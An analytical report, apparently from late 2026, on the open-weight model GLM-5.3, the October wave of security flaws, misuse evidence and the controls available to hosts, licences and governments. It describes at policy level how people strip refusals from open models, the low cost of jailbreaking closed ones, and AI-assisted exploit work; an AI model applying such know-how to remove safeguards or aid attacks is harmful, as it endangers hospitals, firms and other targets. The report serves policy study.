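He infers what would have happened after April from what happened after August, but the two situations differ. By late August, Glasswing's launch partners had had months to search their software for flaws. An accidental release in April would have given attackers and defenders the same model on the same day. A quiet September is therefore some evidence that GLM-5.3 did little immediate damage, but weaker evidence that an open-weight Mythos would have done little.

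A month is also a short time to look for harm, and Lambert was careful to refer only to public evidence. Attackers who steal data have good reason to keep quiet about it, and GTG-1002, the state-backed group behind the 2025 espionage campaign, broke into several organisations before Anthropic noticed.

### What happened in "Black October"

Between 16 and 23 October 2026, five serious security problems became public. According to Sundararajan's *Black October*, cybersecurity practitioners began using that name for the month, and it spread on social media. *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on*, by Hacktron, a security company that works with OpenAI, describes what attackers had done with each problem by the end of the month.

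| Problem | What became public | Known use by attackers |
|---|---|---|
| PHP2Shell | Two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites | Full control of 24 firewalls; widespread attempts elsewhere |
| Plex Media Server | Four flaws in software for streaming films at home | Attackers installed cryptocurrency miners and software that relays traffic |
| Brotli | One flaw in a widely used decompression tool | Listed as exploited; few details public |
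| GitLab | One flaw in a platform for software developers | None reported |
| eMudhra | Eight weak keys used to certify that websites are genuine | None confirmed |

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added all seven flaws in PHP, Plex and Brotli to its list of exploited flaws. That makes seven of eight flaws exploited, since the weak keys at eMudhra were not software flaws. Attackers also targeted an older GitLab flaw that the company had fixed on 12 October.

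Seven out of eight is higher than the usual rate. These flaws got attention because they were unusually serious, and companies disclose many others that nobody is known to have used. Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* describes a graph of rising disclosures that people shared during the panic, and points out that successful attacks have not necessarily risen as fast as reported flaws. Disclosures also go up when defenders search harder, as Mozilla did.

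Some events on the "Black October" lists had happened much earlier. For example, attackers tampered with the update servers of AOMEI Backupper, a file backup program, between April and July, before GLM-5.3 existed.

PHP2Shell was the most alarming of the five because around 70% of websites reportedly run some version of PHP. PHP's developers rated both PHP2Shell flaws 9.2 out of 10 for severity, according to GitLab's *PHP2Shell* (2026), and released fixes on 21 October. CNews' *Positive Technologies представила ноябрьский дайджест трендовых уязвимостей* (2026) reports that Cloudflare counted tens of thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws within 45 minutes of disclosure and hundreds of thousands within two hours.

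Successful break-ins were much rarer. An exploit for PHP2Shell has to suit the server it attacks, so code that works on one server seldom works on another. The security company Wiz had seen no complete successes in its own monitoring data. The clearest damage came from a campaign that the security company Dream described on 26 October, in which attackers took over 24 firewalls in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Two belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government. Palo Alto Networks, which makes the firewalls, independently verified the attackers' tools and results. In November the security company Check Point reported further PHP2Shell attacks on organisations in several countries.

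An attempted attack can create a lot of work for its target even if it fails. Somebody targeted the GitLab server of Alpine Linux, a free operating system, on 20 and 21 October. Its maintainers found no evidence of a break-in but couldn't rule one out, so they rebuilt the server, reset every password and replaced its secret keys.

In *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, Healey (2026) predicted in July that widespread flaws might again cause more incidents than carefully disguised intrusions. He recalled the SQL Slammer worm of January 2003, which led an investment bank to disconnect from the internet for a week. The events of October partly fit his prediction, since a few flaws in common software put a huge number of organisations at risk. But PHP2Shell has to be adapted to each server, which makes it a poor candidate for a worm of that kind.

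### What part AI played in October

Defenders discovered PHP2Shell with the help of AI. The company Calif found the flaws with OpenAI's leading models, and Wiz found them with its own models. Sundararajan writes that researchers had suspected since 2004 that such an attack might be possible but had never produced a working one.

Details of the exploit then leaked before a fix was ready. Amazon recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the official announcement, and didn't know how the attacker had learned enough to try. After the leak, attackers could start from other people's work, whether or not they had a capable model. The Plex attacks also followed a publication, starting about a day after a researcher described the flaws on 16 October. Plex had released its fix in early August.

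The firewall campaign is the best candidate for an AI-assisted attack. Dream found signs of AI-assisted tools on the attackers' computers, but had no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit. Hacktron doesn't identify any model the attackers used. Even when investigators recover an open-source agent program, as Dream did when investigating an earlier attack on Taiwan's government, the program may have used a closed model.

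Hacktron also tested whether models could adapt the PHP2Shell exploit to a new target. Leading closed models did so within hours, but the open-weight models it tried failed. This gives some reason to doubt that open-weight models drove the attacks on PHP, though a skilled attacker could have used one for part of the work. Hacktron also has ties to OpenAI, so it would help to have someone independent repeat the test.

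GLM-5.3's weights came out about seven weeks before the first of these announcements. This timing does not show how many of the attacks, if any, the model caused, and the known details point at least as much to leaks, published research and slow patching. For example, nearly half of the organisations that Wiz found exposed to PHP2Shell were still vulnerable a week after disclosure.

### What Lambert revised

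Critics quoted Lambert's forecast back at him as the October announcements accumulated. The 25 October notes to *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026) included the question of whether he and his co-host had been wrong about open-weight models. He answered at length on 30 October.

He largely stood by the forecast, but he was nervous about it and stressed that he was not a cybersecurity expert. His main concession was that he should have defined "fine". He now expected an expensive change in how the whole industry works with software. He wrote that someone who already expected a difficult period might call that fine, but that the word understated the change for someone who hadn't. He also gave more credit to the people in AI safety who had described a new era of instability in measured terms.

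Lambert reviewed what the other side had said in April to check whether he had been fair. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. Anthropic had written that the fallout from the spread of such abilities "could be severe". Lambert thought both claims were exaggerated. He was more sympathetic to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had predicted chaos. Lambert observed that the chaos had so far affected only people who run large digital products.

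The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Lambert expected more incidents even in his first version, and Anthropic wrote only that the consequences could be severe. Neither said how many incidents, or what losses, would count against its view. Lambert comes closest to a test when he distinguishes a world where technology companies must work much harder from one where public infrastructure stops working. On the evidence so far, the five problems of October belong to the first. But a hospital that lost its patient records would be harmed about as badly in either world, and a great many such losses could occur without any infrastructure failing.

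What happened in October is also a poor test of his claim about open weights, because the models with a documented role in it were closed. It does support his broader point that a dangerous flaw causes harm only when several other things also go wrong.

### Self-hosted models on the open internet

The largest study of how people use self-hosted models predates GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. In January 2026, the security companies SentinelOne and Censys published a 293-day study of models that people ran with Ollama, a popular self-hosting tool. The study covered only computers that anyone could reach over the internet.

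Researchers found thousands of installations of openly released AI models, many of them versions of Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax. About 30% of the computers were in China and 20% in the United States. In hundreds of cases, someone had removed the model's safeguards.

The researchers could read the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave, for about a quarter of the models. They judged that 7.5% of these prompts could enable harmful activity, including fraud, hacking, hate speech and sexual abuse material. That is about 2% of all the models observed (0.25 × 0.075). The true share is uncertain because nobody knows whether the hidden prompts resemble the visible ones.

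A system prompt shows what somebody set a model up to do, and the reported findings don't include a count of victims. A person can also misuse a model that has a harmless system prompt, or none, by typing a harmful request.

The method misses careful criminals, the users who matter most here, because they would not leave a model open to the whole internet. The study therefore observed mainly people who were careless or had nothing to hide. Some of them may be victims themselves, since the study warned that criminals could easily take over these exposed computers and use them to produce spam or phishing messages at the owner's expense.

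Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne compared the situation to an iceberg that the industry doesn't properly account for. The study establishes that people run unguarded models in large numbers and that some have set them up for apparently criminal purposes, but any estimate of how much remains unseen is still a guess.

### Why known cases can't rank open and closed models

Most well-documented cases of agent misuse involve closed models. Anthropic was able to disclose the GTG-1002 campaign and the biology-related accounts it banned because both appeared in its own records. Developers have no such records when users host a model themselves.

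The number of known cases therefore depends on how often misuse is detected as well as how often it happens. Suppose people misuse closed models 100 times and self-hosted models 400 times, and 60% of the closed cases but only 5% of the self-hosted cases become known. The public would learn of 60 closed cases and 20 self-hosted ones. Closed models would appear to be misused three times as often, although self-hosted models were misused four times as often. If there were only 40 self-hosted cases, the public would learn of two, and closed models would appear to be misused 30 times as often when the real ratio was 2.5. Nobody knows the detection rates, so nobody can tell from the known cases which kind of model people misuse more.

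This bias affects comparisons between American and Chinese models. The newsletter *AI Roundup 144* suggested that GTG-1002's choice of Claude might mean that American models were more effective or reliable than Chinese ones. That may be right, but a group that used a self-hosted Chinese model for the same purpose would probably not have appeared in any developer's report. The GTG-1002 case shows that one capable group found Claude useful despite the risk of being caught.

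Closed developers also differ in how much misuse they detect and publish, so one that disclosed no cases could be very safe or could be doing little to look for misuse.

Victims can provide evidence that doesn't depend on the developer. Amazon detected the early PHP2Shell attempt with a *honeypot*, a decoy computer that attracts attackers. A honeypot records an attack whichever model helped to write it, but it usually can't identify the model. Investigators can learn more if they get access to the attackers' machines, as Dream did, but even then the evidence may be ambiguous.

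The organisations that suffer most may also be the least likely to investigate. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that many organisations have spent little on security because they assumed that attackers wouldn't bother with them. Cheaper attacks would undermine that assumption, and the paper predicts that these organisations will improve their defences only after substantial damage. If this forecast is right, much of the added harm will fall on small firms, clinics and local governments, which seldom have the staff to find out how an intruder got in, let alone which model the intruder used.

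### Novices in a laboratory

Biology has far fewer incidents to count, so researchers have turned to experiments. In the most direct one, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. Both groups attempted tasks that together resembled producing a virus from its genetic code.

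The models made no significant difference to the main result. Only four people (5.2%) in the group with models completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the other group.

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models slightly reducing the chance of success or more than doubling it.

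The trial ran in the summer of 2025 with the models of that time, which are much weaker than those of late 2026. It also tested beginners. A trained biologist who needs help with one unfamiliar step might gain more from a model, or might need it less. The participants had no wish to hurt anybody, and the trial left out the secrecy and the later work of turning a virus into a weapon.

The study also did not compare open-weight models with closed ones. It did show that high scores on biology questions did not translate into a clear advantage in laboratory work, which weakens any argument that treats a model's test scores as a measure of the danger from releasing it. In AISI's internal studies, however, novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on one null result.

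The absence of a biological attack would be weak evidence that the risk is low. If such attacks happened at random, on average once a year, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in three years (*e*⁻³ ≈ 0.05). Three years without an attack could therefore rule out a rate well above one a year, but not a rate of one a decade, which would be intolerable if each attack killed thousands of people.

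### Evidence that would settle the dispute

One way to make progress is for each side to state in advance what it expects. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock et al., 2026), published by Harvard's Belfer Center on 15 October, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major one may occur.

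Investigators can check predictions about how an attack happens against a single well-documented case, even if nobody knows how much misuse goes unseen. After a major attack, they would want to know which model the attackers used, where they got it, whether anyone had removed its safeguards and which steps the attackers could not have done without it. A modified copy of an open-weight model on a seized computer would be strong evidence that open release had played a part. Records showing that the attackers had used a closed model whose developer failed to act would count against that developer's controls.

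Even then, the case would show marginal risk only if the attackers had no equally good alternative. If they could have done the same work with a search engine or a closed model whose safeguards cost $58 to break, withholding the weights might not have stopped them. Investigators could test this by trying the same tasks with the other tools available at the time.

A single attack would not show how common such attacks are, and the first may not be typical. For everyday cybercrime, better evidence would come from a random sample of break-ins, chosen without regard to which model the attackers used and all investigated equally thoroughly. If open-weight models turned up in a growing share of these break-ins while total losses also rose, the case for open release would be much weaker. A rise in losses alone would not settle the question, because closed models, leaked exploits and slow patching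 could all cause it. If open-weight models as capable as GLM-5.3 circulated for a year or two and losses in such a sample stayed level, Lambert's forecast would look sound.

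## Who besides the developer can apply controls

When a developer publishes a capable model without lasting safeguards, the websites that distribute its weights and the companies that rent out computers to run it can still make it harder to misuse, and governments can regulate both. These organisations can deter many casual users, but they can't recall copies that people already have. Of all governments, China's was best placed to prevent the publication of GLM-5.3.

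### Sites that distribute the weights

A company that hosts models, such as Hugging Face, can see who uploaded a model, how they describe it and how often people download it, but not how people use it afterwards. Its rules apply to everyone who uploads. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* reproduces a clause that restricts content designed to "gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" or to generate malicious code.

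The word "designed" is open to dispute, because a modified copy may write malware on request even if its maker only wanted a model that never refuses. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in early October 2026 Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had advertised for offensive hacking. But the same person's other models stayed up, including another modified GLM-5.3 that users could download after accepting certain conditions. Another group's version of GLM-5.3 also stayed up, although its description advertised it for offensive cybersecurity and its makers claimed that it had produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and not the others.

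If a site judges models mainly by their descriptions, an uploader can avoid removal by changing a few words. The site could instead send each new model a set of malicious requests and compare its refusals with those of the original model. This would catch unlabelled copies, but it would be expensive for large models. The site would also have to decide whether a lack of refusals breaks its rules, since security researchers have legitimate uses for such models. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* acknowledges that AI models need more analysis than static content does.

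Hugging Face has a partner company scan models for malicious code, according to *Hugging Face*, a page by Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. The scans protect people who download a model, but not anyone they might attack with it.

People can also move a deleted model to another site. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, deleted at least 50,000 models made to imitate real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that users had then uploaded some of them to Hugging Face.

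Removal also tends to come late. Z.AI published GLM-5.3's weights on 25 August, three days earlier than planned, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. (The release therefore came 140 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview, not 143.) By 2 September, Hugging Face had counted 94,403 downloads of the main model and 441,348 of the smaller Flash version. One person can download a model many times, so these aren't numbers of users, but many copies were already in circulation a month before the October removal.

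Taking down modified copies can still be useful. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip out safeguards themselves, but that offering ready-made copies to everyone is a different matter. WXXI News reports that the developer of one tool for stripping out safeguards is already preparing to keep the tool available if hosting sites take modified models down.

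### Companies that run large models for customers

Most people can't run the largest open-weight models on their own computers, because the whole model has to fit in memory. GLM-5.3 uses only about 40 billion of its parameters for each token, according to ilsoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell’AI*. This reduces computation but saves little memory, because different tokens use different parameters. Compression reduces the memory needed but can make a model less accurate, and even compressed versions of GLM-5.3 need substantial hardware.

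The table gives the minimum memory for the weights alone. A common type of data-centre chip has 80 gigabytes (GB).

| Model | Parameters | Memory at one byte per parameter | Memory at half a byte | 80 GB chips needed at half a byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB | 18 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 753 GB | 377 GB | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 321 billion | 321 GB | 161 GB | 3 |
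| A typical small model | 8 billion | 8 GB | 4 GB | None; a laptop is enough |

Running a modified GLM-5.3 at a workable speed takes enormous computing power, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. Someone without such equipment can rent chips and install the model on them, or pay a company that already hosts it. Hosting is usually cheaper for occasional use because many customers share the same chips. Anthropic's eight-hour test of Flash cost $20.40 at Z.AI's prices. Renting the five 80 GB chips needed for uncompressed Flash would cost $120 for the same period, assuming $3 per chip per hour. A criminal group that kept its rented chips busy all day would pay less per job.

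A company that hosts a model can screen its traffic much as the developer of a closed model does. A company that only rents out chips knows who is paying and how much data moves in and out, but it doesn't normally read what customers process. It can check customers' identities and close an account after a victim traces an attack to its servers, but it would seldom notice misuse on its own.

Little is publicly known about how many of these companies check their customers or monitor use. Featherless, a hosting company, offers GLM-5.3 at the same prices as Z.AI. A host that added strict checks would have higher costs and could lose customers to one that didn't. Z.AI appears to have screened very little on its own service when SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 there in August.

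A law requiring all hosts to monitor for misuse, as Narayanan and Kapoor propose, would remove this disadvantage among companies in the same country, but it would not cover hosts abroad.

Hosting companies can't check the use of small models that run on a laptop. Noam Schwartz, head of the AI security company Alice, said in an NPR report carried by WXXI News that anyone with internet access and a laptop that costs about $400 can now remove a model's safeguards and run it. Such a model might write a convincing phishing email, but it would probably fail at a long attack on a hospital's network. Checks by hosting companies are therefore most useful for the most capable open-weight models. If Toner is right that tasks move from large clusters to laptops within a couple of years, the checks will stop working for any given ability in about that time.

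### What GLM-5.3's licence requires

A developer can attach conditions to the weights through a licence. The licence for GLM-5.3 closely follows the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and sell software almost freely. Z.AI added one condition for companies that sell access to the model as a service and, with their affiliates, take in more than $10 billion over any 12 consecutive months. These companies must pass a Z.AI security review before any commercial use.

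This could cover cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not most smaller hosts. It also exempts products that build the model into a specific feature, and services that only pass requests to a model hosted by someone else. A large company could therefore sell access through a smaller host without a review. Z.AI decides what the review covers, so outsiders can't tell whether a company would have to monitor its customers to pass.

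The condition doesn't apply to GLM-5.3 Flash, which Z.AI published under the ordinary MIT licence. Flash had almost five times as many downloads as the main model by 2 September.

A licence doesn't stop a criminal, because the developer can enforce it only by finding the person who broke it and taking them to court. Someone willing to steal patients' records won't worry about a copyright claim. Z.AI would also have little to claim, since its licence explicitly allows people to retrain GLM-5.3 and produce altered versions, and they may remove the model's refusals and publish the result.

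A stricter licence could still influence law-abiding companies. If it banned publishing copies of the model with refusals removed, Z.AI could ask Hugging Face to take them down for breaking the licence, however they were described. The licence could also require hosts of every size to screen requests. These conditions would annoy legitimate users, and some developers might choose a rival's model with fewer restrictions.

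### European rules

The EU AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the European Union, wherever the company is based. Publishing weights on a site where Europeans can download them counts as offering the model. Open-weight developers are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork unless their model poses *systemic risk*, the Act's term for a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models.

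Developers of these models must notify the European Commission, test the models (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. They must also protect the models against theft, although this protection achieves little once anyone can download the weights.

The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate of the training total is

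6 × active parameters × training tokens.

A model with 40 billion active parameters would cross the compute threshold after training on about 42 trillion tokens, so GLM-5.3 could fall on either side depending on how much text Z.AI used. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities are comparable to those of models above it. This matters because Z.AI attributes GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2 to post-training, which can make a model much more dangerous without adding much to its total training compute.

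Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, test a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Z.AI launched GLM-5.3 12 days after these powers took effect. But the Act doesn't require developers to get the Commission's approval before they release a model, and a recall can't reach private copies. A Chinese company with few assets in Europe might also ignore a fine, though it would risk losing European customers. A developer can also avoid the duties by clearly excluding the EU from a model's distribution. Responsibility can then pass to a company that builds the model into a product sold there.

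The Act is less likely to affect people who publish modified copies. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who changes a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Anthropic removed most of GLM-5.3's refusals for a few thousand dollars, far less than a third of the cost of training a leading model.

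### Chinese rules

China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. The assessments mainly cover illegal or politically sensitive content, not whether a model can hack into a hospital's computer systems.

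These rules apply to a chatbot that Z.AI offers to the Chinese public. They don't set a separate test for publishing weights, and they exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. A developer can therefore pass the assessment for its chatbot and publish weights that anyone abroad can modify.

The Chinese government has reasons both for and against a stricter rule. Chinese hospitals and companies use much of the same software as everyone else, so they are exposed to the same exploits. But open-weight models attract foreign users who want an alternative to expensive US models. Axios describes this as a possible economic advantage for China's AI industry.

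### The US programme exempts open weights

In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered a programme in which AI companies voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration settled the details in August but had not published them by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so most of what is known comes from people who attended or heard about official meetings.

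Those accounts agree that the programme covers only closed models. Officials told US companies on 4 August that it would not cover Chinese open-weight models, according to *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* (The Straits Times). *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026, The Wall Street Journal) reports that American open-weight models are exempt too. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also describes the exemption.

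The programme may not cover even some closed models. Ramkumar's sources said that it requests a model only if the model has state-of-the-art hacking ability, and that Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX might not have to take part. SpaceX's AI business develops Grok, which was the cheapest to jailbreak of the four closed models FAR.AI compared. A programme that selects models by ability alone can leave out a slightly weaker model with much poorer safeguards.

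The administration wants to support American open-weight developers. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said regulation would strangle the industry's growth and be obsolete within 48 hours. The government can test an open-weight model after publication without the developer's help, as CAISI could with GLM-5.3. But CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, 23 days after the weights came out. CAISI could still warn defenders, but it was too late for Z.AI to withhold the weights.

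The voluntary programme therefore tests only the models that a company can still withdraw. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has proposed an independent regulator modelled on the body through which the US financial industry polices itself. The Straits Times reports that AI companies would have considerable influence over the safety reviews.

### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed stronger powers. None of the bills below had become law when the reports on them appeared.

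| Proposal | What it would do | Limit for open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Make developers give the Energy Department detailed information before deployment | Gives the most protection if officials act before the weights are public |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June | Require safety plans, published risk assessments and independent audits every six months | Covers only developers of the most powerful models with over $500 million in annual revenue |
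| House "kill switch" bill, July | Let the government shut down or restrict risky models | Can't shut down private copies |
| Senate draft, September | Create a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models | Can't prevent publication abroad |

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would let the department nationalise a technology it considered too dangerous, according to Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026), which opposes the bill. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) links the July bill to the break-in at Hugging Face. The Senate draft would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

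The Obernolte–Trahan draft is the most detailed. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model might do this by helping to develop a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyber attack or acting harmfully without meaningful human oversight. Companies that break the rules could pay up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

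A single hospital break-in would usually fall below these limits. Thousands together could cause more than $1 billion in damage, but a developer might argue that it could not have foreseen this. According to CNA's *US House lawmakers release draft bill to prohibit state AI rules*, the draft would also prevent states from requiring tests before release. Open-weight developers below the revenue limit would then face neither the draft's federal duties nor state testing rules.

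Press accounts of these proposals describe no specific rule for modified copies. The revenue limit in the Obernolte–Trahan draft would exclude a volunteer who removes a model's refusals and uploads the result. Some lawmakers know about the problem; House members watched a demonstration of modified models in April, according to WXXI News. A law could ban people from distributing copies made for crime, but enforcers would have to distinguish those copies from security researchers' tools, as Hugging Face does under its policy.

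### Testing and foreign releases

After testing GLM-5.3, Anthropic called for governments to independently test sufficiently capable models, including GLM-5.3's successors. Kumari reports that Anthropic also wants developers to put safeguards around models with advanced hacking ability. Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious users can do, though they acknowledged that the model can also help defenders.

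A government could learn what a model can do by testing it before public release. For an open-weight model, the test should include a copy with its refusals removed, as OpenAI's test of gpt-oss-120b did. Unless the government could delay or stop publication, a bad result would only give defenders a warning.

The main objection to national rules is that they don't bind foreign developers. In June, the US government was still debating how to release Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when GLM-5.2 was already available to everyone. If the United States delays its own companies' models while Chinese developers publish theirs, defenders may lose access to good tools without attackers losing much. One security researcher told Axios that he uses leading models to anticipate new kinds of attack and worries that restrictions would make this harder.

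This objection is stronger against testing rules for developers than against rules for distributors. A government can't order Z.AI to withhold its weights if the company is outside its reach, but it could require websites and hosting companies that operate in its territory to screen the use of any sufficiently capable model, wherever the developer is based. An attacker could avoid this screening by downloading the weights from a foreign site and self-hosting them, but would need the equipment or money to do so.

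A ban on hosting a foreign model would go further, but it would hurt the legitimate US businesses whose use of Chinese models Amodei did not want to stop. A duty to screen requests would let these businesses keep using them while making misuse through ordinary hosting services harder.

### What would have changed the GLM-5.3 release

A test of hacking ability required by China would have had the best chance of stopping or delaying the release. Z.AI held back the weights for 11 days after launching the model, so it could have waited for the result. China's existing rules on chatbots did not require such a test.

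If Z.AI had joined a US-style programme and allowed 30 days of testing from launch, the weights would have come out on 13 September, 19 days later than they did. Defenders would have had more time to install fixes, but a voluntary programme could not have forced Z.AI to wait or cancel the release. The actual US programme exempted open-weight models and was aimed at US companies.

The European Commission could have demanded information about GLM-5.3 if the model counted as a systemic risk. The Commission would have had difficulty completing its own tests in the 11 days before publication, especially so soon after its enforcement powers began. A later order could have limited distribution in Europe but could not have removed copies already downloaded.

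If the US government had the power to block unsafe models, it might have kept GLM-5.3 off American distribution sites and hosting services. Z.AI could still have published the weights in China, and skilled attackers could have downloaded them from there. Casual users would have had more trouble getting access, particularly to the main model, which most of them can't run at home.

Checks by Hugging Face and hosting companies would not have stopped Z.AI from releasing the model, but they could have made it harder for some people to misuse. Hugging Face could have tested modified copies as they appeared in the first days after publication. Hosting companies could have screened requests for exploits, with exceptions for verified defenders. Both measures would have been less effective for Flash, which a small group could more easily run on its own equipment.
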